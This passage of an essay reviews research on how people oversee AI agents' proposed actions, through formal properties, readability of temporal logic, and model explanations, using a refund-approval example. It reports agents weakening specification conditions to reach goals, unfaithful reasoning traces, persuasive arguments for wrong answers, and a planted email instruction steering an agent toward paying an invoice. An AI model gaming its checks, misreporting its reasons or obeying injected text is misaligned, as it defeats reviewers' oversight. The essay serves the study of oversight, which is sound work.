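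Specifications for real software are harder to get right. Ma and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 write specifications for 500 real bug reports, and 56% survived an audit in which other AI agents searched for counterexamples. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* cites a benchmark on which 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a planning language had the right meaning. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) reports higher rates, 89.7% with one model and 75.7% with another. Its system handles individual assertions and generates several candidates before choosing one. A single refund condition is closer to this task than to a full specification for a software repair. Newer models probably do better on all of these tasks, but even one wrong condition in ten would be a lot for a policy with 24 formulas.

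The most direct way to find a mismatch is to try the property on cases with known answers. The shop could take an old batch of genuine double charges, add one customer who paid once, and run the check on both versions. The original three conditions would pass both, so the shop would find the gap within minutes. Asking a model to judge the specification is less reliable. In tests by Agarwal and colleagues, a model judge missed 26% of the failures that execution caught.

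A judge has difficulty partly because it knows what the formula is supposed to mean. Amster and colleagues therefore have one model describe the formula in English without seeing the original request, and a second model compare the description with the request. For the refund batch, the description would refer to cards, amounts and a total, while the request is about customers charged twice. On contracts for short programs, the method caught 94.5% of the defective ones and accepted 91.7% of the sound ones. Every defective contract had passed formal verification. With the strongest judge model, the method had almost no advantage over a single well-briefed judge, at least in a variant where the judge also saw the formula.

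*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) applies back-translation to rules about who may access what, which are closer to an agent's permissions. This check found 94.6% of 650 planted errors and wrongly flagged 4.5% of correct rules. Planted errors, such as a swapped action or a wrong resource, may be easier to spot than a condition nobody thought of.

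Solvers can help with the other failures. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) uses one to check whether a condition can ever apply and whether anything can violate it. This would expose the "duplicate" condition if the solver were given the reasons the payment system can record. The same method translates a requirement several times and tests whether the translations are equivalent. If they keep differing, the English probably has more than one reading, and a person should choose between them.

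### Who writes the property

If the agent that proposes the refunds also writes the property, the reviewer is relying on the model again. An agent that misunderstands "charged twice" can write the same misunderstanding into the property, and its refunds will pass the check.

In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models a written requirement and a faulty program, without revealing the fault, and asked for a specification. A faithful specification would make the program fail verification. Each model produced one for only about a quarter of the 903 programs, though the test could not classify many of the most complex ones. Between 3.7% and 9.2% of the programs, depending on the model, passed verification despite being wrong. In most of those cases, the model had copied the program's mistake into the specification.

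Ma and colleagues found that an agent that wrote its own specification and verified its repairs against it fixed no more bugs than an unaided agent. Supplying a correct specification, however, raised the success rate from 85.0% to 95.1%.

*Specula* (2026), which describes a system that uses coding agents to model software formally, warns that an agent rewarded for reaching a goal may weaken the required conditions to get there. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) guards against this by fixing the specification in advance and comparing it with the version the model returns. This catches any clause the model has added, dropped or changed, but not mistakes in the original specification.

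### Reviewing once, enforcing many times

The best defence of guarantees is that experts can review a property once and a machine can then enforce it thousands of times. In that review, the experts can test the property on old cases, argue about ambiguous words and consult whoever wrote the policy, which nobody does for a single approval request.

Suppose experts spend four hours on one property, which then replaces a 30-second human check on each of 1,000 approvals. The individual checks would have taken 8 hours and 20 minutes, so the property saves more than half the time and breaks even at 480 approvals. If a reviewer still spends ten seconds on each request, looking for harms the property doesn't cover, the total rises to about 6 hours and 47 minutes, and the break-even point moves to 720.

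Reviewers and properties differ in how they make errors. Suppose ten of the 1,000 requests are bad, all with the same fault. A reviewer who catches half of them lets five through. A property lets none through if it covers the fault, and all ten if it doesn't. On average, the property does better whenever the experts' chance of covering the fault exceeds the reviewer's chance of catching it in a given request. If reviewers caught faults at the 13.6% rate in Anthropic's test, the experts would need only a better than 13.6% chance of covering the fault. A gap in the property lets the same fault through every time until somebody notices, but correcting it protects every later approval, whereas catching one reviewer's lapse doesn't prevent the next.

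The argument fails when the property is used too few times. If a one-off clean-up involves forty refunds, checking them by hand at 30 seconds each takes 20 minutes, one-twelfth of the four hours needed for the double-charge clause. A shop that handles double charges every week could justify the work. The property also never reaches its break-even point if the policy or the payment tool changes every 300 approvals and each change requires a full new review.

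Reviewed rules also transfer poorly between settings. When Zhang and colleagues applied rules developed on one benchmark to a second, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 10.0% of ordinary tasks, compared with 60.0% under rules made for the second benchmark.

Conditions such as "original card" and "amount within the charge" apply to almost every refund, so it makes sense to review them carefully once. The condition that decides whether this batch is right comes from the user's request. For a one-off task, a person or, often, a model has to write that condition from scratch, and the reviewer has to read it before approving.

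## How well people read formal properties

A reviewer shown a property has to understand each condition and then work out what the conditions together still allow. Many researchers assume that people can do this because formal languages have exact meanings. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers that called temporal logic specifications interpretable by humans, none of which had tested the claim on anyone except their own authors. Siu and colleagues therefore ran an experiment.

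### Rules for capturing a flag

Signal temporal logic is a language for rules about quantities that change over time, such as a robot's position. The operator G means "at every step" in a given interval, and F means "at some step" in it. Suppose a robot has 30 steps to reach a flag, and loses if it ever comes within one space of an opponent. It follows this rule:

F[0,30](robot at flag) ∧ G[0,20](distance to opponent > 1)

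The rule requires the robot to reach the flag by step 30 and to keep its distance from opponents up to step 20. A robot that avoids every opponent and reaches the flag in time obeys the rule and wins. But a robot that bumps into an opponent at step 22 and reaches the flag at step 25 also obeys the rule, even though it loses.

Siu and colleagues gave 62 adults rules of this kind for a slightly harder game, in which a team had to fetch a flag and carry it home past opponents who never moved. Thirteen of the participants were familiar with formal methods, the use of logic to specify and check systems. For each rule and starting position, participants chose one of three answers:

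- The rule is valid, because every plan that follows it wins.
- The rule is invalid, because no plan can follow it.
- The rule is invalid, because a plan could follow it and still lose.

Each person judged 30 cases. Some rules appeared as formulas, some as English text with each condition on its own line, and some as decision trees, which branch on whether each condition holds.

Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the rules were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants preferred the English text, but the format made no detectable difference to accuracy, which suggests that unfamiliar symbols were not the main difficulty. The length and nesting of the rules made no detectable difference either.

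Participants who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were very confident in both their right and wrong answers. Across all participants, confidence was only 0.09 standard deviations higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A manager would therefore gain almost nothing by letting reviewers approve whatever they felt sure about.

### Why these errors become false approvals

The errors leaned towards acceptance. On valid rules, participants gave more right answers than wrong ones, and the difference was 0.82 standard deviations. On rules that allowed a loss, they gave more wrong answers than right ones, by 1.12 standard deviations. (This measure is Cohen's d, which is not the d′ of signal detection theory.)

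Accepting a valid rule is like approving a good action, and accepting a rule that allows a loss is like a false approval. Someone who leans towards answering "valid" has a high H and a high F. They look competent when the properties are sound, but let bad actions through when a property has a gap. Some wrong answers on the faulty rules were "no plan can follow it", which would at least lead to a refusal, but people generally leaned towards "valid".

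Siu and colleagues suspect that participants looked for one winning plan and stopped once they found it. That would amount to running the consistency test, which shows only that a safe outcome is possible, when the question called for the violation test. A reviewer could easily make the same mistake with the refund batch by imagining only forty customers who paid twice and whose refunds meet all three conditions. To find the gap, the reviewer has to imagine a customer whose refund meets the conditions but who is owed nothing.

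### Practice and feedback

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried to improve people's judgment by making them work through examples. They recruited 55 adults, most of whom judged ten rules each for a game like that in the example above. A control group only answered "valid" or "invalid". Another group had to draw plans before answering. To choose "valid", they had to draw three plans that obeyed the rule and won, and to choose "invalid", they had to draw one that obeyed the rule and lost. A last group did the same, but software rejected any plan that broke the rule.

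Average accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The control group scored 62%, the group that drew plans 66%, and the group that also received feedback 67%. These differences were not statistically significant, and drawing plans roughly doubled the time people spent. With about 15 people in each group, the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

The scores of 45% in the first study and 65% in the second are not directly comparable, because guessing gives 33% with three possible answers and 50% with two. If people either knew the answer or guessed at random, they knew it in about 18% of cases in the first study and 30% in the second. This comparison is still rough, because Hurley and colleagues used rules about twice as long and excluded eight people who had given up.

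The drawings help explain the errors. On invalid rules, wrong answers were more likely than right ones to come with plans that obeyed the rule. These participants evidently understood the rule well enough to follow it but missed the plan that would lose. One participant used a better method and imagined that the robot was trying to get caught. If that robot could not be caught, the participant only had to check whether it would reach the goal in time.

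However, Hurley and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between valid and invalid rules. The evidence for a tendency to answer "valid" therefore comes mainly from the first experiment, and the tendency may depend on the task. The judgment was difficult in both experiments.

### From grid games to refunds

Neither experiment closely resembles an approval request. The participants were new to the games, few knew formal methods well, and none had software to work out the consequences of a rule. Siu told MIT News (2023) that the rules were equivalent to a paragraph of text at most, much shorter than those of any real system. Siu also said the team did not mean to predict how people would perform in practice.

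A solver could have done much of the participants' work by searching for a counterexample, because the conditions for winning were exact. People are needed when part of the aim is missing from the formal conditions. Familiarity with the task might help them then, since someone who handles refunds every day may immediately think of single payments. But single payments could also seem so obvious to that reviewer that they assume the check covers them.

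Participants also had a harder question than a reviewer does, because they had to consider every plan that a rule allowed. A reviewer judges one batch of refunds and can look at the customers in it. The experiments are closer to the work of experts who review a property once for many uses. The results give little reason for confidence that those experts will notice a gap just by reading the property and thinking about it, which strengthens the case for also running the property on old batches.

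### Misreading "until"

Some errors arise earlier, when people misunderstand a single formula. Linear temporal logic describes the order of steps without clock times. Its G and F operators cover the whole sequence from the current step onwards, X means "in the next step", and x U y ("x until y") means that y eventually happens and x holds at every step before it.

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested people who had already encountered this logic. Two groups of university students got 23% and 24% of their translations from formulas into English wrong, and researchers got 15% wrong. Translating from English into formulas was harder. Both student groups got 47% wrong, and the researchers got 28% wrong.

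Suppose the shop gives an agent access to its payment system under this property:

access U finished

In everyday English, someone who may keep a key until Friday gives it back on Friday. Some of the people in the study read formulas the same way, and would take this one to mean that access ends when the refunds are finished. In fact, the formula requires access before that point and places no condition on access afterwards. The following sequence satisfies it:

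| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent has access | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Refunds are finished | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The agent still has access at step 4 and could keep it forever. A property that ends the access would be:

access U (finished ∧ G(not access))

A reviewer who misread the original formula would approve a permanent permission in the belief that it was temporary.

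People also tend to read an "always" into formulas that don't contain one. The formula payment → X(receipt), where the arrow means "if … then", has no G ("always") in front of it, so it applies only to the first step. An agent that first looks up a customer can then make any number of payments without receipts and still satisfy the formula. Several of the researchers misread a formula of this kind as a rule about every step. As with "until", the mistake makes the property look stronger than it is.

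Some misreadings make a property look weaker than it is, so they are less likely to lead to a false approval. For example, nine of the eleven students who explained their reasoning aloud overlooked, at least once, that x U y requires y to happen eventually.

These students read formulas that used English words such as "always" and "until" instead of letters. They still made the errors, and the word "until" may even have contributed to one of them. But better names can help. When X was named "after", some students misunderstood it, so Greenman and colleagues changed the name to "next_state", which their data suggest was an improvement.

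Siu and colleagues reanalysed the questions in which people judged whether a sequence satisfied a formula. Right answers clearly outnumbered wrong ones except on a set of sequences that violated their formulas. This fits the idea that people find it harder to recognise a failure than a success.

### Formulas, text and trees

In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) did find that format affects performance. They showed 231 people short clips of a simulated car on a motorway and asked what it would do next. Each participant then received the car's decision rules as a tree, a plain text description, a simplified text with indentation, or a short program of if-else statements, and answered again. All four formats contained the same rules.

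People who saw the tree predicted the car's behaviour more accurately than those who saw either text, but participants rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree or the program. People with little background in computing did relatively better with the simplified text, so the tree may not be the best choice for every reviewer.

The tree may have helped here because predicting the next move means following a single branch. Siu's participants had to consider every plan that a rule allowed, and a tree doesn't make that search much shorter. A tree might therefore help a reviewer see why one refund passed but not help an expert find gaps in the refund rules. In both studies people liked text more than its effect on their accuracy justified, so a company that chose its approval screen by reviewers' preferences could easily choose the wrong one.

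Plain language can also accompany a requirement instead of replacing it. *From Regulation to Requirements* (2026) describes a system that derives software requirements from regulations. In its study, 25 practitioners read such requirements before and after seeing explanations of them, and the rate at which they identified concerns rose from 40.0% to 59.2%. That is encouraging, because reviewers of a property need to find concerns. But seeing the requirements a second time may have helped by itself, and the practitioners' confidence rose as well.

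Translating a formal rule into English can introduce new errors. *Generation of Human Comprehensible Access Control Policies from Audit Logs* (2026) uses a language model to summarise rules about who may access what. A different model judged the summaries 96% to 99.8% accurate for sets of 8 to 22 rules, but only 90% accurate for a set of three, because the summary had wrongly merged two overlapping rules. A manager reading that summary could only find the mistake by checking the original rules. The scores also measure only how well the English matches the rules, so they don't show whether managers understand it.

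### Counterexamples and worked traces

Concrete cases, such as the counterexample from a failed check, spare readers some of the work of imagining them, but a model checker's raw output is hard to read. *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 41 engineers at Bosch, and 44% rated formal notation as at least slightly hard to understand. Of the eleven who considered themselves experts, five found it hard and three found it easy.

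In a separate test, 13 engineers first looked at the raw output of a failed check on an airbag system, and four correctly identified all the conflicting requirements. The engineers then saw a counterexample for a power-steering system, with an explanation that listed the conflicting requirements in structured English, highlighted the state in which the fault appeared, and gave the actual and expected values. This time, nine engineers identified all the conflicting requirements.

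The power-steering system was the more complicated of the two, which counts in favour of the explanations. But the same people took both tests in the same order, and the study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. In both tests the checker had already found the fault. The study therefore supports explaining failed checks clearly, for instance by listing the three customers once the double-charge condition exists. It does not show that people would notice if the condition were missing.

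A trace, or worked sequence of steps, can also show what a property allows. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues tested several groups of students, as well as people at a research symposium on temporal logic. The symposium group described about 20% of formulas wrongly but misjudged whether a trace satisfied a formula only 8% of the time. Students who had not yet had a lecture on the subject got 48% of descriptions and 27% of trace judgments wrong.

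Part of that gap comes from the form of the questions. People who guess on a yes-or-no question are right half the time, but a guessed description is almost never right. If every wrong trace judgment was a guess, about as many guesses were right. The share of traces that people could not judge was then roughly double the error rate, or 17% for the experts (the symposium group) and 54% for the beginners (the students). By this estimate, the experts did slightly better with traces than with descriptions, and the beginners did no better.

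Traces are more useful when software chooses them well. Consider two attempts to express "the agent pays exactly once", adapted from an example about a blue light that Prasad, Nelson and colleagues (2025) use in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*:

(not pay) U (pay ∧ X(G(not pay)))

F(pay ∧ X(G(not pay)))

The upper formula is correct. The lower one requires only that there be a last payment, so the agent could pay five times. Few reviewers would see this from the symbols. But almost anyone shown a sequence with two payments could tell that it was unacceptable, and that answer rules out the lower formula.

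*Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a language model proposes several formulas for a request. Software takes a pair of them, finds traces that satisfy one and violate the other, and asks a person to accept or reject each trace. This repeats until one formula is left, or until none is left and the software reports a problem. In a user study, people with essentially no knowledge of the logic used the method on sets of three to nine candidate formulas. They classified a median of 8 to 13 traces, depending on the set. This shows that beginners can manage the work, but not that they reliably end up with the right formula.

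Eight to thirteen judgments are a lot for approving a single refund, but very few if the resulting property will check thousands. The method can expose a missing condition only if the candidate properties differ on it. If the user wants refunds only for double charges and some candidates leave that condition out, the software could show a refund to a customer who paid once, and the user would reject it. If every candidate leaves it out, they would all accept that refund, so it would never come up as a case they disagree on.

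Siu and colleagues suggest showing people examples of behaviour beside a specification, and Hurley and colleagues suggest generating edge cases automatically. On the refund screen, the software could pick a charge from the payment records that meets all the conditions but differs visibly from the batch, such as one with no second payment. "This refund would also pass" is much easier to object to than a list of conditions with something missing. None of these studies tested such a display on approval requests, and its value would depend on whether the software happened to choose a revealing difference.

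### Do simple limits avoid the problem?

People will probably understand "Total under 5,000 dollars", which contains no nested conditions and no "until". Comments from the engineers at Bosch support this. One said that a conflict between x < 10 and x > 20 is easy to spot, but that it is already hard if one condition uses y and something elsewhere links y to x. Another found errors in ordinary true-or-false formulas much easier to spot than errors in rules about time.

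Research on another kind of technical guarantee also suggests that people understand short statements fairly well. *You do understand that people don't trust technology?* (2026) tested explanations of trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a computer that keep data safe from other software on the same machine. Non-experts answered 86.5% of the first five true-or-false questions correctly and 71.5% of the last five. Both scores are well above the 50% expected from guessing, but even on the first five questions, more than one answer in eight was wrong. Non-technical wording helped people understand who could access the data, and explaining what the technology prevents helped them understand that it guards against malicious software.

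Even a simple limit on "total" refunds can be ambiguous. If "total" means one batch, an agent could submit two batches of 4,900 dollars and both would pass, but if it means everything refunded that day, the second would fail. Adding a few words to the screen, such as "including 1,200 dollars already refunded today", can make the meaning clear.

More seriously, readers may fill in what a familiar condition leaves out. Siu and colleagues describe earlier research in which computer scientists trained in Z, another specification language, fell back on everyday reasoning when a specification referred to real things. "Refund goes to the original card" may prompt this, because a refund ordinarily implies that somebody is owed money, while the condition specifies only where the money goes. In a classroom study they also cite, students recognised the symbols of Z correctly 89% of the time but interpreted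 incomplete operations correctly only 63% of the time.

Simple wording therefore probably keeps reviewers from misreading symbols, but they must still notice what the conditions omit. A good readability test would measure both comprehension and the ability to notice omissions. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) describes a planned test in which software engineers and language models will answer questions about formal specifications. One specification will contain a deliberately wrong clause, to catch readers who answer from memory instead of reading. The test will also include trap questions that the specifications do not answer. For the refund batch, a suitable trap question would be "Does the check establish that every customer paid twice?" A reviewer could understand all three conditions, wrongly answer yes, and approve the three refunds that nobody was owed.

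## How model explanations are made and how they change what reviewers accept

In the refund example, the model writes that it confirmed a double charge for all forty customers. A reviewer might wonder whether that is true, or whether it is why the model chose these customers. An explanation is faithful if it reports the factors that produced the choice. An explanation can be true or faithful without being both, as four versions of the example show.

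| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **True: all forty paid twice** | The agent matched order numbers and writes that it did | The agent copied the names from a complaint email and writes that it matched order numbers |
| **False: three paid once** | The agent matched names and amounts and writes that it did | The agent matched names and amounts and writes that it matched order numbers |

A refund is right or wrong regardless of how the agent found the customer, so for this decision an explanation's truth matters more than its faithfulness. But faithfulness helps a reviewer who can't check the claim directly. A reviewer told that the agent matched names and amounts may realise that a customer who bought two identical gifts would also match. The version at the bottom right leaves out that clue.

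Sometimes the agent's reason for an action is why a reviewer should reject it, and an accurate explanation can leave that reason out. Suppose someone plants instructions in an email that lead the agent to request payment of an invoice. The agent could describe the supplier, the amount and the due date accurately without mentioning the email, and the reviewer would not know that the payment should be refused.

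An explanation's plausibility is how convincing it seems, which is separate from its faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) describes models' explanations of their own answers as highly plausible but questionably faithful.

### Traces, summaries and accounts written afterwards

A language model writes piece by piece, choosing each piece based on the text so far. The timing of an explanation therefore affects what it can reveal.

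A model generates its reasoning trace before its answer, and the trace is part of the input when it generates the answer, so the trace can influence the choice. But the trace may leave out other influences, and the steps it contains may not be the ones that affected the answer.

A summary condenses the trace and may be written by a different model. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) says that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users summaries instead of full traces. A summary could easily omit doubts and false starts that might have warned a reader.

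When a model explains an action it has already chosen, it can write a reasonable case for the action whether or not those reasons played any part in the choice. On an approval screen, the model writes this explanation after it picks the action but before the action runs. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that the model has no access to the internal process behind its answer, because it writes the explanation in the same way as it wrote the answer.

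To test whether an explanation is faithful, researchers often change something it gives as a reason and check whether the answer changes. If the agent attributes a refund to a duplicate entry in the payment records, but still proposes the refund after somebody deletes that entry, the duplicate probably wasn't the reason. Models often fail tests like this. Some still label a text as positive or negative after researchers remove every word that expresses a feeling. But the tests are unreliable too. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a model can give different answers to the same question, and that deleting a comma can change its answer, so one changed answer is weak evidence that the explanation was faithful.

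The research from 2025 and 2026 does not support treating a trace as a full record of a model's reasons. Palod and colleagues cite *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), whose title states its finding. They also cite experiments in which correct traces were only loosely related to correct answers.

Reviewers can't tell from an explanation's text whether it is faithful. Palod and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people who saw one response at a time found responses with unfaithful explanations as trustworthy as those with genuine ones. Finding out how reviewers use explanations therefore requires experiments on reviewers.

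### Five displays for hard science problems

Palod and colleagues compared all three kinds of text. They took problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam and had DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, answer them. Their participants had finished high school, so they could follow an argument about the problems but mostly couldn't solve them. Each person judged whether the model was right on eight problems, four of which it had got wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. The experiment randomly assigned 25 people to each of five displays:

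- the answer alone
- the answer and the full reasoning trace
- the answer and a summary of the trace
- the answer and an argument for it, written afterwards
- the answer and arguments both for and against it, written afterwards

Another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments, so they were not R1's account of its own reasons.

Accepting a wrong answer is like a false approval. The paper's main table gives recall, which is the share of right answers that people accepted (H), and precision, which is the share of accepted answers that were right. Because right and wrong answers were equally common, the share of wrong answers accepted follows from those two:

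F = H × (1 − precision) / precision

With the answer alone, that is 60.9% × 46.7 / 53.3, or about 53%. Overall accuracy should then be the average of H and 1 − F, which comes to 53.8%, exactly the reported figure. The other four displays pass the same check. (A separate table in the paper gives rates that differ by a point or two, which doesn't affect the argument.)

| Display | Right answers accepted (H) | Wrong answers accepted (F) | Sensitivity (d′) | Leaning towards yes |
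|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.9% | 53.3% | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 52.1% | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Argument for the answer | 75.0% | 58.3% | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| Full reasoning trace | 76.0% | 55.2% | 0.58 | 0.42 |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative" and that only the two-sided display improves people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A display that persuaded without informing would raise both H and F and leave d′ unchanged. Traces raised H by 15 points but F by only 2, and gave a slightly higher d′ than the two-sided display. Even the one-sided argument gave a higher d′ than the answer alone.

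People who read arguments for and against an answer were about as likely to accept it as people who saw only the answer, while those who read a reasoning trace or a one-sided argument were much more likely to. This makes the two-sided display attractive when false approvals do serious harm, but it doesn't show that the display helps people tell right answers from wrong ones.

The experiment is also too small to rank the displays. Each display produced 92 or 96 judgments of wrong answers. People accepted 56 of 96 wrong answers after a one-sided argument and 45 of 96 after a two-sided one, so the largest gap in the F column is only eleven judgments. If every judgment were independent, the 95% interval for that gap would run from 3 points in favour of the one-sided argument to 25 points in favour of the two-sided one. The true uncertainty is greater because each person made several judgments.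 The differences in d′ are no clearer, with the two-sided display scoring 0.34 higher than the answer alone and a standard error of about 0.26.

If the rates were exact and held in a workplace where 100 of 10,000 actions were bad, reviewers would let through 47 bad actions with the two-sided display and 55 with the trace. But they would refuse about 3,200 good actions with the two-sided display and 2,370 with the trace. The two-sided display would therefore add roughly 100 false refusals for each additional bad action stopped, which few companies would accept for refunds.

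No display made people good at the task. The best d′ here is less than half the 1.26 that Hossain and colleagues' reviewers reached with only a short description of an agent's action. The low scores were partly intended, since Palod and colleagues wanted people who couldn't check the answers themselves.

When participants had no idea how to solve the problem, their judgments were 58.9% accurate with the trace, 56.7% with the two-sided display and 46.7% with the answer alone. When they thought they might solve it given more time, accuracy was 64.0% with the two-sided display and 61.7% with the trace. These subgroups are even smaller, but the results don't suggest that traces are especially dangerous for the people who depend on them most.

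A muddled trace may warn a reader who can't follow the mathematics, and a polished argument written afterwards would remove that warning. People found the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer 83.0% of the time and the trace only 56.5% of the time, although R1 wrote only the trace on the way to its answer. They accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they found it unhelpful, but they judged more answers correctly when they found it unhelpful (66.7%, compared with 55.8%). Nobody assigned people to helpful or unhelpful traces, though, so the cause is only a guess.

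### Following advice more often without judging it better

Larger experiments have compared recommendations with and without reasons. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) recruited 320 people to make 20 predictions each. Half judged from a short profile whether a student would pass a course, and the other half whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's predictions, which were right roughly 70% of the time. Some saw only the predictions, and others also saw a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

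The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy, but people followed the AI significantly more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw only the prediction. Extreme persuasion produced a smaller increase, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language unconvincing.

Following a mostly correct model more often should raise people's accuracy. With a model that is right 70% of the time, accuracy stays level only if acceptance of wrong predictions rises 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as much as acceptance of right ones. In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues also found that people who saw only the prediction followed it noticeably more often when it was right than when it was wrong, and that explanations weakened that difference.

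This result is less favourable to explanations than the d′ figures from the science problems. It comes from a bigger, preregistered experiment, although the analysis of wrong predictions was not preregistered. The results might conflict because a student's profile gives readers usable evidence that an explanation can distract them from, whereas an exam problem they can't solve gives them little.

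The same pattern appeared among people doing real work. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at MIT Solve, a programme that funds social ventures. The 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions while screening 48 proposals for a global health challenge. They worked unaided, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or with the recommendation and a written rationale. The rationales made evaluators follow the AI more often, but their decisions were no better than those of people who saw only the recommendation.

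This is the study behind press reports in 2026 that explanations suppress "productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects a faulty recommendation. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) quotes a newer version of the paper, which attributes the effect to persuasive text replacing independent checking. The 2025 abstract reports that evaluators with either kind of AI help did better than unaided ones, but the newer version reports an improvement only for recommendations without explanations.

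In this experiment, rationales had the most effect when the AI recommended rejecting a proposal, so the harm was that evaluators rejected ideas an expert panel would have advanced. An agent that asks for approval always argues in favor of its action, so the same deference would lead reviewers to approve actions they should reject. The experiment didn't test this, however, and people may be easier to persuade to reject something than to approve it.

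An earlier paper on the same experiment, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues' *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), found that evaluators followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when it gave a rationale on subjective criteria, which call for personal judgment. The rationale made no significant difference on objective criteria, which evaluators could check against the application. The 72 experts responded in much the same way as the 156 other evaluators, so hiring specialists may not solve the problem. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a medical study in which explanations sometimes did more harm than good when doctors and laypeople judged images of skin.

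### Good arguments for wrong answers

Reviewers most need protection when a bad action comes with a convincing explanation. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) studied this case by having a model write explanations for right and wrong answers to exam questions. They varied the explanations' reasoning, evidence, tone and layout, then removed those that an automated judge rated least trustworthy. Next, 205 people each rated their trust in 40 answers, 30 of them wrong, on a scale from 1 to 7.

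The explanations did almost nothing to help people tell wrong answers from right ones. In the roughly 65% of cases where people said they had based their rating on the explanation, average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When people relied on their own knowledge, which did help, the averages were 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

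The most trusted explanations of wrong answers read like expert writing, with a neutral tone and citations or statistics. Flattery and emotional appeals earned less trust in most subjects. Warning people about pushy or gushing explanations would miss the ones most likely to deceive them. Trust in wrong answers was also about one point higher on hard questions than on easy ones.

However, everyone in the experiment saw explanations, so it can't show that explanations made people trust wrong answers more than they would have trusted the answers alone. A trust rating also differs from an approval, since someone who rates an answer 4.5 out of 7 might still refuse to let an agent send money based on it.

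In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 people a ten-question quiz with two options per question and rewards for correct answers. Of these, 180 worked alone. The others chatted during the quiz with either a human persuader or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader had secret instructions to argue for either the right or the wrong answer, and the human persuaders earned money when they succeeded.

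The two bottom rows below apply the earlier formulas to the average rates. They are rough, because people varied a lot.

| | Claude | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|
| Followed an argument for the right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Followed an argument for the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.31 | 1.42 |
| Leaning towards yes | 0.55 | 0.33 |

Claude's main advantage over humans was that people agreed with it more readily, whichever side it took. For wrong answers, the difference was 10.3 points (95% interval 5.9 to 14.8). Liu and colleagues attribute part of this difference to words that express total certainty, such as "completely". Claude's messages were also about five times as long as the human ones, but the evidence that length mattered is weaker.

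Claude's arguments raised people's accuracy by 12.2 points over working alone when it argued for the right answer, and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for the wrong one. At those rates, its arguments would help people on balance if it were right more than about 55% of the time (15.1/(12.2 + 15.1)). The same calculation gives about 68% for a second experiment, which used DeepSeek v3 and a partly different set of questions. Good agents are right far more often than that, so their explanations could easily improve the average decision. But approval requests are meant to catch the few bad actions, and a confident argument for a bad action makes the reviewer less likely to catch it.

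Readers can resist a model's wrong arguments. Over the ten questions, compliance with Claude's wrong arguments fell by about 1.6 points per question, while compliance with its right ones showed no clear decline. After people had stayed confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed its later arguments 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. They could discount Claude's arguments this way only because they sometimes knew the answer. A reviewer who has never caught the agent making a false claim doesn't have that reason to doubt its next one.

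Claude was also instructed to persuade, and it could reply to objections. An agent that makes an honest mistake writes one short explanation and has no instruction to defend it. These experiments therefore show how much model-written arguments can sway people, and an ordinary explanation probably sways them less.

### When prose helps

Some explanations improve decisions. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 30 people to accept or reject plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms. For plans from a language model, half of which were wrong, people judged an average of 1.52 out of 2 correctly without an explanation and 1.76 with one. The difference is statistically significant and appears to directly support showing reviewers the model's explanation.

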